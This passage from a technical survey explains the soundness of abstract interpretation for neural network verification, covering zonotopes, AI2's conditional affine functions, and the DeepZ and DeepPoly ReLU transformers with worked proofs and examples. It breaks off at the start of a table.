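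One change is to make the domain smaller, for example by replacing polyhedra with boxes, which loses precision. Another is to add the missing intersections. If a domain can describe a number as "positive" or as "even" but not as both, then the set {2, 4, 6} has two incomparable descriptions, and adding "positive and even" gives it a best one. On a web page about abstract interpretation, Cousot calls the result of adding every missing intersection the Moore completion. It always restores a Galois connection, but a computer may be unable to store its elements. For polyhedra, the completion has to include the disc and every other closed convex set. Zonotopes have the same problem, because every closed and bounded convex set is an intersection of tilted boxes, which are zonotopes.

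The alternative is to keep the domain and choose one of the sound descriptions, preferably a minimal one. Verifiers that use zonotopes or linear bounds do this, and they need a definition of soundness that does not depend on which description is chosen.

The most general framework in the 1992 paper starts from a bare relation that specifies which abstract elements correctly describe which concrete sets. With a concretisation function, the relation becomes

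a describes S if and only if S ⊆ γ(a).

This definition does not use α. The Cousots commonly add the assumption that every concrete set has at least one description, which a designer can guarantee by including an element ⊤ that describes everything. A network verifier needs only some element a₀ that satisfies X ⊆ γ(a₀), so it can use zonotopes even though no zonotope covers the whole plane. When X is a box, a₀ can describe it exactly.

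The 1992 paper proves soundness for this framework by induction on the steps of the computation. For a network, this is the usual layer-by-layer argument, which starts from X ⊆ γ(a₀) and requires only that each layer be locally sound. The proof holds even if a smaller description exists.

### Definitions in current use

Work on numerical domains adopted the weaker framework. Amato and Scozzari (2012), for example, link the concrete and abstract domains only by an order-preserving concretisation map. Papers on neural networks state the soundness condition in several ways, which can make their guarantees look different.

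AI2, the 2018 analyser of Gehr and colleagues, keeps an abstraction function but requires only that it overapproximate, S ⊆ γ(α(S)). Gu and colleagues use the same requirement in 2025. Both define a transformer f# as sound if f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every a, which is hypothesis 6.5 from 1977. DeepPoly, a linear-bound domain from 2019, uses only γ. Each abstract element gives every neuron i two numbers, lᵢ and uᵢ, and two linear functions of earlier neurons, Lᵢ and Uᵢ. Its concretisation is the set of all neuron values x with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ and Lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ for every i.

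ProveSound, a recent tool that checks transformers automatically, uses a condition that looks stronger, because it ranges over sets as well as abstract elements:

f(c) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every a and every set c ⊆ γ(a).

The two conditions are equivalent. If the ProveSound condition holds, choosing c = γ(a) gives f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)). Conversely, suppose f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) and take any c ⊆ γ(a). Since f is monotone, f(c) ⊆ f(γ(a)), so f(c) ⊆ γ(f#(a)). The proof doesn't use α or require f# to be monotone.

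Soundness can also be checked one point at a time, because f(γ(a)) consists of the outputs f(x) for the points x in γ(a). A transformer f# is therefore unsound exactly when some abstract element a and some point x in γ(a) give an f(x) outside γ(f#(a)). Suppose a programmer implements ReLU on intervals by sending [l, u] to [max(0, l), u]. This rule works whenever u is at least 0. But for a = [−2, −1] it returns [0, −1], which contains no numbers, while ReLU(−1.5) = 0, so the rule is unsound. Sending [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)] fixes it.

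### The cost of having no best choice

Suppose the α of a zonotope analysis selects one minimal description for each set, and selects the square for the triangle T. Let Q be the parallelogram with corner (−1, 1). Then T ⊆ γ(Q), but α(T) ⊑ Q is false because the square is not inside Q. A Galois connection requires these two statements to be equivalent. Order preservation also fails, since T is a subset of Q but the square that α assigns to T is not. Cousot and Cousot proved in 1992 that an α that selects minimal elements still guarantees S ⊆ γ(α(S)), and gave small abstract counterexamples to the Galois connection equivalence and order preservation.

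The abstraction form of local soundness, α(f(S)) ⊑ f#(α(S)), can now fail for a sound transformer. If f# returns Q for the ReLU layer, it is sound because Q covers every output. But α maps those outputs to the square, which does not fit inside Q, so the abstraction form fails even though the concretisation form holds.

The formula α∘f∘γ still gives a sound transformer, but the result depends on the choices built into α, and no choice is best for every purpose. The absolute-value network goes on to add y₁ and y₂. A network that subtracted them would compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. The three parallelograms lead to these output ranges:

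| Fourth corner of the parallelogram | Range of y₁ + y₂ | Range of y₁ − y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| (−1, 1) | [0, 1] | [−2, 1] |
| (1, −1) | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] |
| True range | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |

The square gives the exact range for the difference, but a range twice as wide as the true one for the sum. The other two are exact for the sum, even though each contains points that no ReLU can produce, such as (−1, 1). A verifier that selects a zonotope for the hidden layer before analysing what follows cannot determine which will give the tighter range. Every range in the table contains the true one, so any resulting proof is sound, although a poor choice of zonotope can prevent the verifier from finding a proof.

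With a Galois connection, a designer can compare any transformer with α∘f∘γ and tell how much imprecision comes from the transformer and how much from the domain. Without one, this benchmark disappears. Inclusion still ranks some pairs of results but leaves others incomparable, and a numerical measure does not necessarily help, since all three parallelograms have area 1. Gu and colleagues accept that there is in general no single best sound transformer and that different ones trade precision against cost. (Boxes remain an exception, though the best box for this hidden layer is the square, with its poor bound on the sum.)

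Without a best abstraction, a designer also can't follow Cousot and Cousot's recommendation to derive an analysis from the program's semantics rather than invent one and verify it afterwards. No formula determines the right transformer, so the designer has to propose a rule and then prove it sound.

### Probabilities in place of inclusion

All of the 1992 frameworks keep a relation that specifies when an abstract value correctly describes a concrete one. Probabilistic abstract interpretation, as Alessandra Di Pierro and Herbert Wiklicky proposed it in 2000, replaces this relation. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) applies the method to neural networks.

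The concrete objects are now probability distributions over values, written as vectors, and a linear map A converts them into distributions over abstract elements. The map back, G, is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of A, defined by the conditions that A∘G and G∘A are the orthogonal projections onto the ranges of A and G. When A merges several values into one, G divides the probability evenly among them. The abstract transformer is A∘f∘G, with f acting on distributions and A taken for the output space, so it has the same form as α∘f∘γ. But an orthogonal projection finds the nearest vector in a subspace, and the result need not contain everything the original did. Zhang and Wiklicky describe the framework as "not safe" because it analyses the average case, whereas the classical theory covers the worst case.

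Their first example has two inputs, each an integer from −3 to 3 with equal probability, and two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The abstract elements are negative, zero and positive, which have probabilities 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7 for each input. The analysis gives a probability of 4/7 that both neurons are zero and 3/7 that both are positive. This is correct, since 28 of the 49 input pairs have a sum of zero or less.

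When the inputs are real numbers from −3 to 3, the starting probabilities of negative, zero and positive become 1/2, 0 and 1/2. Zero is still a permitted input, so anyone who treats probability 0 as impossible could prove false properties, just as random sampling misses a property's only failing input.

The grid method can also lose outputs. Zhang and Wiklicky replace the 10,000 points of a fine grid in each unit square with one point at the square's centre, which carries their total probability. This reduces the calculations for a layer from 490,000 to 49. Consider the map that doubles the first coordinate, starting with all the probability in the square centred on (0, 0). The map leaves the centre in place, so the analysis keeps all the probability in that square. But the square also contains (0.4, 0), which the map sends to (0.8, 0), in the neighbouring square. The reported region omits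 this output, so the approximation does not guarantee that the region includes every possible output.

Spreading the probability back over all 10,000 points before applying the layer would give the neighbouring square its share. But that loses the gain in efficiency, and it still covers only the points on the fine grid. A steep enough layer can send a point between two grid points to a square that neither grid point reaches.

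Zhang and Wiklicky instead use the method to describe the tendencies of a digit classifier with 887,530 parameters. They divide each image into 16 blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and make every block entirely dark or entirely bright, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns stand for 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images. They find, for instance, that a bright bottom-right corner makes the network more likely to classify an image as 2 or 9. Such findings don't bound the network's output for an image that differs from all 65,536 patterns.

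## 2010 to 2018: the soundness condition applied to neural networks

Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), applied the 1977 conditions to a neural network. They knew of no earlier attempt to formally verify a learned function of this kind, and a later survey, *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), treats their paper as the start of the field. They wanted to prove that a network's output stays within a fixed interval [l, h] for every input in a box. They described sets of numbers by intervals and kept the Cousots' word "consistent" for a sound abstraction. Albarghouthi's textbook wrongly dates the first interval analyses of networks to 2018.

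### A robot arm and three hidden neurons

Their networks had one hidden layer, and its activation function was the logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Writing ν for the network and ν# for its abstract version, they required

ν(X) ⊆ γ(ν#(α(X))) for every set X of inputs.

For intervals of real numbers, hypotheses 6.3 and 6.4 make this condition equivalent to 6.5, which starts from an abstract element instead of a set.

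They checked the property with HySAT, a constraint solver, and gave it only linear constraints, so they replaced the curve σ with a staircase of boxes. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so σ rises by at most p/4 over any distance p. To bound σ on an interval, they rounded both endpoints down to multiples of p. The lower bound is the value of σ at the rounded lower endpoint, and the upper bound is p/4 plus the value of σ at the rounded upper endpoint. With p = 0.5, the endpoints of [0.3, 0.8] round to 0 and 0.5, which gives bounds of 0.5 and about 0.747. The true range of σ on that interval is about [0.574, 0.690]. At the two ends of the curve, they used the bounds 0 and 1.

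The solver then looked for an interval of inputs whose abstract output extended outside [l, h]. If it found none, the network was safe. If it found one, the program ran the real network on the midpoint of that interval. An output outside [l, h] refuted the property. Otherwise, the staircase might have caused the alarm, so the program divided p by 1.1 and tried again.

Pulina and Tacchella tested the method on a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. The network had three hidden neurons. All 141 training positions lay within 0.35 m of the centre, and cross-validation (training repeatedly with one example held out) gave a typical error of 0.024 m and a largest error of 0.123 m. Even so, the program found inputs that produced outputs outside ±0.35 m, some of them outside ±0.55 m. The tightest output range it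 could prove was ±0.575 m. For one combination of angles, the network predicted 0.484 m where a simulator gave 0.17 m, an error more than twice as large as any in the cross-validation.

They also tried to repair the network by adding such inputs to the training data. Automatic retraining brought the provable range down to ±0.45 m. But retraining produces a different function, which needs its own proof, and adding one example sometimes made previously provable bounds unprovable.

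Solving time rose steeply with precision. For a network with three hidden neurons, the solver took 0.13 seconds to prove the loose range ±0.65 m with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. Image classifiers have thousands of hidden neurons.

### Layers as conditional affine maps

In AI2, Gehr and colleagues dispensed with the solver and passed one abstract element through the network layer by layer. To avoid a separate soundness proof for every kind of layer, they wrote all layers in a small language of conditional affine transformations, or CAT functions. There are three ways to build one:

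- An affine map x ↦ Wx + b is a CAT function.
- Given conditions E₁, …, Eₖ and CAT functions f₁, …, fₖ, the function that returns fᵢ(x) for the first condition Eᵢ that x satisfies is a CAT function. Each condition combines comparisons of the forms xᵢ ≥ xⱼ, xᵢ ≥ 0 and xᵢ < 0.
- The composition of two CAT functions is a CAT function.

A ReLU on coordinate i returns x unchanged if xᵢ ≥ 0. If xᵢ < 0, it multiplies x by the identity matrix with row i replaced by zeros. A full ReLU layer applies this operation to each coordinate in turn.

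Convolutional layers, the main component of many image classifiers, slide a small grid of weights (a filter) over the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. This operation is an affine map whose matrix has the same few weights in every row, in shifted positions, and zeros elsewhere. A 2 × 2 filter fits into a 4 × 4 image in nine positions, so its matrix has 9 rows and 16 columns, with the filter's four weights in each row.

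Max pooling replaces each block of numbers with its largest number. As a CAT function, it first applies a matrix that reorders the entries so that each block's members are adjacent, then applies one conditional function per block. For a block of four numbers, the conditional function has four cases, one for each possible position of the maximum, and in each case an affine map deletes the other three numbers.

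### Meet, join and Theorem 1

An abstract domain needs three operations to handle CAT functions, plus the element ⊥ for the empty set. The first, which Gehr and colleagues call Aff, is a sound transformer for affine maps. The second is the meet, a ⊓ E, which restricts an abstract element a to the points that satisfy a condition E. The third is the join, a ⊔ b, which covers everything that a or b describes. Meet and join may add points but must not lose any:

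γ(a) ∩ E ⊆ γ(a ⊓ E)

γ(a) ∪ γ(b) ⊆ γ(a ⊔ b)

(E stands here also for the set of points that satisfy the condition.) The transformer for a conditional function restricts a to each case, processes the cases separately and joins the results:

f#(a) = f₁#(a ⊓ E₁) ⊔ … ⊔ fₖ#(a ⊓ Eₖ).

Theorem 1 of the AI2 paper states that for every CAT function f and every abstract element a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)),

which is hypothesis 6.5 again. Gehr and colleagues remark only that this follows from the definitions, but the argument is worth writing out. It goes by the three ways of building a CAT function.

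For affine maps, the theorem follows directly from the assumption about Aff. For a conditional function, let x be any point in γ(a), and let Eᵢ be the first condition that x satisfies. Then x lies in γ(a ⊓ Eᵢ), so fᵢ(x) lies in γ(fᵢ#(a ⊓ Eᵢ)), which is contained in the concretisation of the join. Conditions may overlap, for instance when two numbers tie for the maximum of a block. The transformer then processes the same point in both cases, which can add outputs but cannot remove any.

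For compositions, suppose that f₁# and f₂# are sound transformers for f₁ and f₂. Then

f₂(f₁(γ(a))) ⊆ f₂(γ(f₁#(a))) ⊆ γ(f₂#(f₁#(a))).

The first inclusion holds because f₁(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f₁#(a)), by the soundness of f₁#, and f₂ preserves inclusion between sets. The second holds because f₂# is sound at the abstract element f₁#(a). So f₂#∘f₁# is a sound transformer for f₂∘f₁. Repeating the argument for each remaining layer gives a sound transformer for the whole network, which Gehr and colleagues denote by N.

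Miné's *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants* (2017) states the same result for programs in general. The outer concrete function must preserve order, as functions applied to whole sets always do, but the abstract transformers need not. Miné adds that composing exact transformers, those with f(γ(a)) = γ(f#(a)), gives an exact transformer. Affine maps are exact on zonotopes, so an analysis with zonotopes loses precision only at the conditional steps.

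Theorem 1 applies only if the three operations are sound, which Gehr and colleagues assume. AI2 took its domains from Apron, an existing library for analysing numerical programs. A mistake in a join would make the analyser unsound without disproving the theorem.

### The rules for boxes

Boxes have the simplest transformers, and Albarghouthi derives them from two rules. The first is for weighted sums c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, where each xᵢ is in [lᵢ, uᵢ]. Each term cᵢxᵢ lies between the smaller and the larger of cᵢlᵢ and cᵢuᵢ, so adding up the smaller values gives a lower bound for the sum, and adding up the larger ones gives an upper bound. For example, if x is in [5, 10] and y is in [20, 30], then 3x + 2y is in [55, 90]. The second rule is for functions f that never decrease, including ReLU and the logistic function. They send [l, u] to [f(l), f(u)], because l ≤ x ≤ u implies f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u).

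On the absolute-value network with x in [−1, 1], these rules give [−1, 1] for both x and −x. The ReLUs turn both intervals into [0, 1], and the final addition gives [0, 2], twice the width of the true range. The interval for each hidden neuron is exact, but the box also includes the combination (1, 1), which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

Zonotopes can avoid this kind of loss. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a network adds x and −x for x in [0, 1]. Boxes give [−1, 1] for the sum. With zonotopes, the two terms have opposite coefficients on the same ε, so the sum is exactly 0.

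### Three links between the inputs and the verdict

To prove a robustness property (X, C), AI2 abstracts the input region, applies the network's transformer N# and checks the result against C. The verdict "proved" depends on three inclusions:

1. X ⊆ γ(α(X))
2. N(γ(α(X))) ⊆ γ(N#(α(X)))
3. γ(N#(α(X))) ⊆ C

The concrete transformer N preserves inclusion, so the first line implies N(X) ⊆ N(γ(α(X))). By the second line, N(γ(α(X))) ⊆ γ(N#(α(X))), and by the third, γ(N#(α(X))) ⊆ C. Hence N(X) ⊆ C.

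If the first inclusion fails, the analysis has left out some inputs, and its proof is correct but for a different property. For example, a brightening region should let pixels with intensity at least 1 − δ brighten. If a programmer tests for intensities strictly above 1 − δ instead, a pixel at exactly 1 − δ stays fixed, and the proof does not cover images in which that pixel is brighter. Brightening regions are boxes, so a zonotope can describe them exactly. Regions of rotated images are not zonotopes. Gehr and colleagues suggest covering them with a set of zonotopes, which requires showing that the set covers the whole region.

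A mistake in a single layer can break the second inclusion, which is Theorem 1. Suppose the code for weighted sums sends [l, u] to [cl, cu] without checking the sign of c. In the absolute-value network with x in [−1, 1], it returns [1, −1] for −x, which contains no numbers. The ReLU rule turns this into [1, 0], and adding the other neuron's interval [0, 1] gives [1, 1]. This implies that the output is always 1, although f(0) = 0. The code applies the ReLU and addition rules correctly, and the final interval shows no sign of the error.

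The third inclusion often fails even in a sound verifier, which then returns "unknown". The check is unsound if it accepts an inclusion that does not hold. AI2 checks the inclusion by restricting its result to the outputs that violate C. If the restriction is ⊥, the result contains no such output, because a sound meet never loses points. When C requires the digit 7 to have the highest of ten scores, AI2 needs nine checks, one for each other digit that might score as high or higher.

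Miné gives an example of a meet that does lose points. A domain for signs has the four elements ≥0, ≤0, ⊥ and ⊤. In the precision order, the largest element below both ≥0 and ≤0 is ⊥, so ⊥ is the natural candidate for their meet. But both elements describe sets that contain 0, and this meet loses it. If an analysis of the absolute-value network returned ≥0 and then used this meet to look for outputs of zero or less, it would find none and wrongly report that the output is always positive. Adding an element for {0} to the domain removes the problem.

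### The four points, worked through

The AI2 paper's running example is the one with inputs (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) and the affine map y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, y₂ = x₂. The smallest box containing these inputs, with x₁ in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3], is too large to prove y₁ ≥ −2 because the rule for weighted sums gives y₁ the range [−3, 3].

For the zonotope that encloses the same inputs, substituting its two coordinates gives

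y₁ = 2(1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂) − (2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃) = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃.

The extreme values are ±(0.5 + 1 + 0.5), so y₁ lies in [−2, 2], which is just enough to prove the property. This range is tighter than the box's because ε₁ appears in both 2x₁, with coefficient 1, and x₂, with coefficient 0.5, and the subtraction leaves 0.5. The box treats the two coordinates as independent, which amounts to adding the coefficients to get 1.5. The general polyhedron in the AI2 paper gives a still tighter range for y₁ of [−1, 2], which is exact for the four points.

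The example continues with a ReLU on each coordinate. Only y₁ can be negative, so the analysis splits the zonotope on that coordinate into two parts, one with ε₂ in [0, 1] and the other with ε₂ in [−1, 0]. In the second part, the ReLU sets the first coordinate to zero, which leaves the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3). That segment lies inside the first part, so the join of the two is the first part.

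Gehr and colleagues then check that the network assigns label 2 to all four inputs, which they write as y₂ ≥ y₁. On the final zonotope, y₂ − y₁ = 2 + ε₃ − ε₂. This is never negative, since ε₃ is at least −1 and ε₂ is at most 1, so the proof succeeds. It would fail for y₂ > y₁, which is false because the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) give tied scores.

This zonotope cannot prove y₁ ≥ 0, which is also true because a ReLU never returns a negative number. Setting ε₁ = −1, ε₂ = 0, ε₃ = 1 gives the point (−1, 2), where y₁ is negative. Boxes give y₁ in [0, 3] and y₂ in [1, 3] after the ReLU. This proves y₁ ≥ 0 but not y₂ ≥ y₁, because the box contains (3, 1).

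AI2 can also use several abstract elements at once to represent the union of their sets, so a join can keep both elements. The number of elements might double at every ReLU, so AI2 sets a limit and merges pairs of elements whose centres are close together when the number exceeds that limit.

Two zonotopes are enough to analyse the absolute-value network exactly. Its first affine map gives (ε, −ε). Splitting at the first ReLU gives (ε, −ε) for ε in [0, 1] and (0, −ε) for ε in [−1, 0]. The second ReLU turns the first zonotope into (ε, 0) and leaves the second unchanged. Their union is exactly the L-shaped set of hidden values, so the output range is [0, 1].

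### What AI2 could prove in 2018

Gehr and colleagues evaluated AI2 on 20 networks, trained either on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The largest were convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons. For each dataset, they combined ten images with six brightening bounds δ from 0.001 to 0.085, giving 60 properties. Each pixel could brighten independently, so a proof also covers images that are partly in shadow.

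Zonotopes proved far more properties than boxes did on the MNIST networks. On the convolutional network, boxes proved nothing for δ of 0.025 or more, while zonotopes proved 80% of the properties at both 0.025 and 0.045. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties and zonotopes proved 43. The difference was smaller on the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, where boxes proved 25 and zonotopes 35. Theorem 1 covers both domains, so the additional proofs are equally sound, but they required more computation. Analyses with general polyhedra took several days even on the smallest networks, and Gehr and colleagues left them out of the results.

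The share of properties proved fell as δ grew, but some of the unproved ones may be false, since wider regions are more likely to contain real adversarial examples.

Gehr and colleagues compared AI2 with Reluplex, the complete verifier that Katz and colleagues had published in 2017, giving Reluplex a limit of one hour per property. On networks of up to 600 neurons, the two programs proved roughly the same properties. On six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 with up to 64 zonotopes proved 57 of the 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. On nine layers, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex none. Without the time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for a property that AI2 had already proved. Counting only proofs favours AI2, because AI2 cannot refute properties, while Reluplex refuted some properties of the nine-layer network and supplied counterexamples.

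Gehr and colleagues also compared ways of training networks to resist an attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attack computes one direction in which to change an image and takes a step of size ε along it. The results for all steps up to δ form a line segment, which a zonotope describes exactly. For 20 images, they searched for the largest δ at which AI2 could prove that the label stays the same. The average δ was 0.026 for an ordinary network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two of the defences, and 0.209 for the third, a method by Aleksander Madry and colleagues that trains on stronger, multi-step attacks.

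Soundness makes each of these figures a valid lower bound on the network's resistance to this attack, but it does not guarantee that the figures rank the networks correctly. A figure can be low because the network is fragile or because the analysis is imprecise on it. The segments also do not cover attacks that move in other directions.

AI2's networks are small by present standards. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though its inclusion does not mean that any tool proved its properties. The leading tools are still built on abstract domains. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck, in second place, combines zonotopes with linear bounds and several other techniques. Its developers built it over two months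 with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT, in third place, and CORA, in sixth, use zonotopes.

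## 2018 to 2020: proofs that particular transformers are sound

AI2 handled each ReLU by splitting the zonotope and rejoining the parts, which was slow and often imprecise. From 2018, researchers wrote faster rules for particular layers, and each rule needs its own proof that f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)). The proof takes an arbitrary abstract element a and an arbitrary point x in γ(a), and shows that f(x) lies in γ(f#(a)).

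### DeepZ: a band around the ReLU

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a verifier that handles each ReLU with a single formula. Let x be the ReLU's input and y its output, and let l and u be the smallest and largest values that x takes on the zonotope. If l > 0 then y = x, and if u ≤ 0 then y = 0. Both cases are exact. The remaining case is an unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u.

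Here the rule sets y to λx, where x is the input, plus a constant and a multiple of a new weight ε that ranges over [−1, 1]. (The weights of a zonotope are usually called noise symbols.) In the plane of x and y, this describes a band of slope λ between x = l and x = u, and the band must contain the graph of the ReLU.

To find the thinnest band, consider the difference ReLU(x) − λx for a slope between 0 and 1. It falls from −λl at x = l to 0 at x = 0, then rises to (1 − λ)u at x = u. The lower edge of the band is therefore y = λx, and its height must be the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. The first of these grows with λ and the second shrinks, so the height is smallest where they are equal, at λ = u/(u − l). The height is then −ul/(u − l). Slopes below 0 or above 1 need taller bands. With μ for half the height, the rule is

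y = λx + μ + με, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The band's area is its height times u − l, so this band also has the smallest area, which is how Singh and colleagues state the result. They considered minimising the volume of the whole zonotope, but that takes too much computation and would prevent them from treating neurons one at a time. Zonotopes have no best abstraction, so a designer has to pick a criterion, and the soundness proof does not depend on the choice.

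For that proof, take any point of the input zonotope. Some choice of the existing noise symbols produces it, and gives x a value between l and u. ReLU(x) then lies between λx and λx + 2μ, so

ε = (ReLU(x) − λx − μ)/μ

lies in [−1, 1]. Keeping the old symbols as they are and giving the new one this value produces the point with y = ReLU(x), so the output zonotope contains it.

On the absolute-value network with x = ε₀, both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. The hidden neurons become

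y₁ = 0.5ε₀ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₁

y₂ = −0.5ε₀ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂.

Their sum is 0.5 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂, which has the exact range [0, 1], where boxes gave [0, 2].

The proof holds only if ε is a new symbol, because ε must be free to take whatever value the formula requires. If a programmer reused ε₀ in place of ε₂, y₂ would be 0.25 − 0.25ε₀, whose range [0, 0.5] excludes the value 1 that ReLU(−x) takes at x = −1.

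The time DeepZ takes to analyse one ReLU grows linearly with the number of noise symbols. On a convolutional MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1, DeepZ reached a verification accuracy of 97% and took 133 seconds on average.

### DeepPoly: two lines and two numbers

A zonotope's band has parallel edges, so its lower edge falls below zero. For x in [−1, 1], DeepZ allows y = −0.5 at x = −1. DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), does not require the edges to be parallel. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used verifiers of its kind.

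DeepPoly numbers all the neurons in order and treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables. An abstract element a consists of the linear bounds Lᵢ and Uᵢ and the numbers lᵢ and uᵢ for each variable xᵢ. In the 2019 paper, the concretisation uses only the linear bounds:

γ(a) = {x : Lᵢ(x) ≤ xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ(x) for every i}.

The numbers lᵢ and uᵢ must satisfy the invariant that lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every point x in γ(a) and every i. Some later papers, including *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), add these bounds to the definition of γ. The two definitions describe the same set whenever the invariant holds.

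For y = ReLU(x) with x in [l, u], the rule has three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, both linear bounds on y are 0, and so are both numbers.
- If l ≥ 0, both linear bounds are x, and the numbers are l and u.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper bound is u(x − l)/(u − l), the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower bound is λx, with λ either 0 or 1, and the numbers are λl and u.

In the third case, the domain can store only one of the lower bounds y ≥ 0 (λ = 0) and y ≥ x (λ = 1). Each choice leaves a triangle in the xy-plane, with area u(u − l)/2 for λ = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for λ = 1. DeepPoly picks the smaller triangle, so λ = 0 when u ≤ −l and λ = 1 otherwise. Storing both bounds would make the analysis exponential, because a sum of p such neurons would have 2ᵖ different lower bounds.

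The area of DeepPoly's triangle is never larger than that of DeepZ's band, which is −ul. The two areas are equal when u = −l, but when l = −1 and u = 3, the triangle's area is 2 and the band's is 3. A smaller area at one neuron does not always give a tighter bound at the output, but in Singh and colleagues' experiments DeepPoly was more precise than AI2 and DeepZ on every benchmark.

### The ReLU proof

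The proof rests on a lemma about single numbers, Lemma 4.1 in the paper. If l < 0 < u, l ≤ x ≤ u and 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1, then

λx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

If x is negative, then max(0, x) = 0, λx ≤ 0 because λ is not negative, and u(x − l)/(u − l) ≥ 0 because x ≥ l. If x ≥ 0, then max(0, x) = x, and λx ≤ x because λ ≤ 1. Multiplying the right-hand inequality, x ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), by the positive number u − l gives xu − xl ≤ ux − ul, which simplifies to −xl ≤ −ul. This holds because −l is positive and x ≤ u.

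Theorem 4.2 states that the ReLU rule is sound. For any abstract element a, when any point in γ(a) is extended with y = max(0, x), the earlier variables keep their values and bounds, so only the bounds on y need checking.

1. If u ≤ 0, the invariant gives x ≤ 0, so y = 0, as the new bounds require.
2. If l ≥ 0, the invariant gives x ≥ 0, so y = x, again as required.
3. If l < 0 < u, the invariant gives l ≤ x ≤ u, and Lemma 4.1 gives both bounds on y.

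The first two cases are exact, but the third loses precision. All three use the invariant, so a separate theorem has to show that the rule preserves it. In the third case, any point that satisfies the new linear bounds has λl ≤ λx ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) ≤ u, because l ≤ x ≤ u.

The lemma covers every slope from 0 to 1, including the two endpoints that DeepPoly uses. A verifier can therefore search for the slopes that give the tightest final bounds without a new soundness proof. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) presents the rule in this general form, with DeepPoly's version as a special case.

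### Why the lower number cannot be zero

When λ = 1, the rule stores l as the numeric lower bound for y. Singh and colleagues warn that storing 0 instead would be incorrect, even though a ReLU's output is never negative.

Let x range over [−1, 2]. Since u = 2 is larger than −l = 1, the linear bounds are x ≤ y ≤ (2/3)(x + 1). At x = −1, y can be anything from −1 to 0, so γ(a) contains the point (−1, −1). A numeric lower bound of 0 on y would exclude this point and break the invariant.

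Suppose that the next layer applies another ReLU, z = max(0, y). Because the numeric lower bound for y is 0, the second case of the rule sets z = y. But the concrete ReLU maps (−1, −1) to (−1, −1, 0), where y is −1 and z is 0. The local soundness condition therefore fails at this abstract element, and the proof for the whole network no longer holds.

No real output is missing in this example, because the network never produces (−1, −1). If γ included the numeric bounds, as in the later definition, a lower bound of 0 would remove this point from γ(a) and the same rule would be sound. Whether a transformer is sound depends on the exact definition of γ, so a proof for one version of a domain does not automatically apply to another.

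### Back-substitution

For an affine layer, xᵢ = v + Σ wⱼxⱼ, DeepPoly uses the expression on the right as both the lower and upper linear bound, which is sound and exact. The remaining work is to compute the numeric bounds lᵢ and uᵢ, which determine the case and the linear bounds used for the next ReLU.

DeepPoly computes numeric bounds on xᵢ by substituting linear bounds, which gives tighter results than inserting the previous layer's numeric bounds. To find the lower bound lᵢ, it starts from the expression for xᵢ and replaces each variable that has a positive coefficient by its lower linear bound and each variable that has a negative coefficient by its upper one. It repeats this until only a constant is left. The process stops because each linear bound refers only to earlier variables. No replacement can raise the value of the expression at any point in γ(a), so the final constant is at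 most xᵢ throughout γ(a). The upper numeric bound comes from the same procedure with the lower and upper linear bounds swapped.

On the absolute-value network, both ReLUs have u = −l, so DeepPoly chooses λ = 0:

0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 0.5 + 0.5x

0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x.

The upper bounds add up to 1 because x cancels, so DeepPoly gets the exact range of y₁ + y₂, which is [0, 1]. It also gets the exact range of y₁ − y₂, [−1, 1], while DeepZ's formulas give [−1.5, 1.5]. The pairs (y₁, y₂) that satisfy DeepPoly's bounds for some x form the triangle that has no smallest enclosing zonotope.

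### Twelve variables

The running example of Singh and colleagues is a network with two inputs in [−1, 1], two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, and two outputs, x₁₁ and x₁₂. The aim is to prove that x₁₁ is always larger than x₁₂, which would mean that every input gets the same label. The table gives DeepPoly's bounds, with the boxes for comparison.

| Variable | Linear bounds | DeepPoly's numbers | Box |
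|---|---|---|---|
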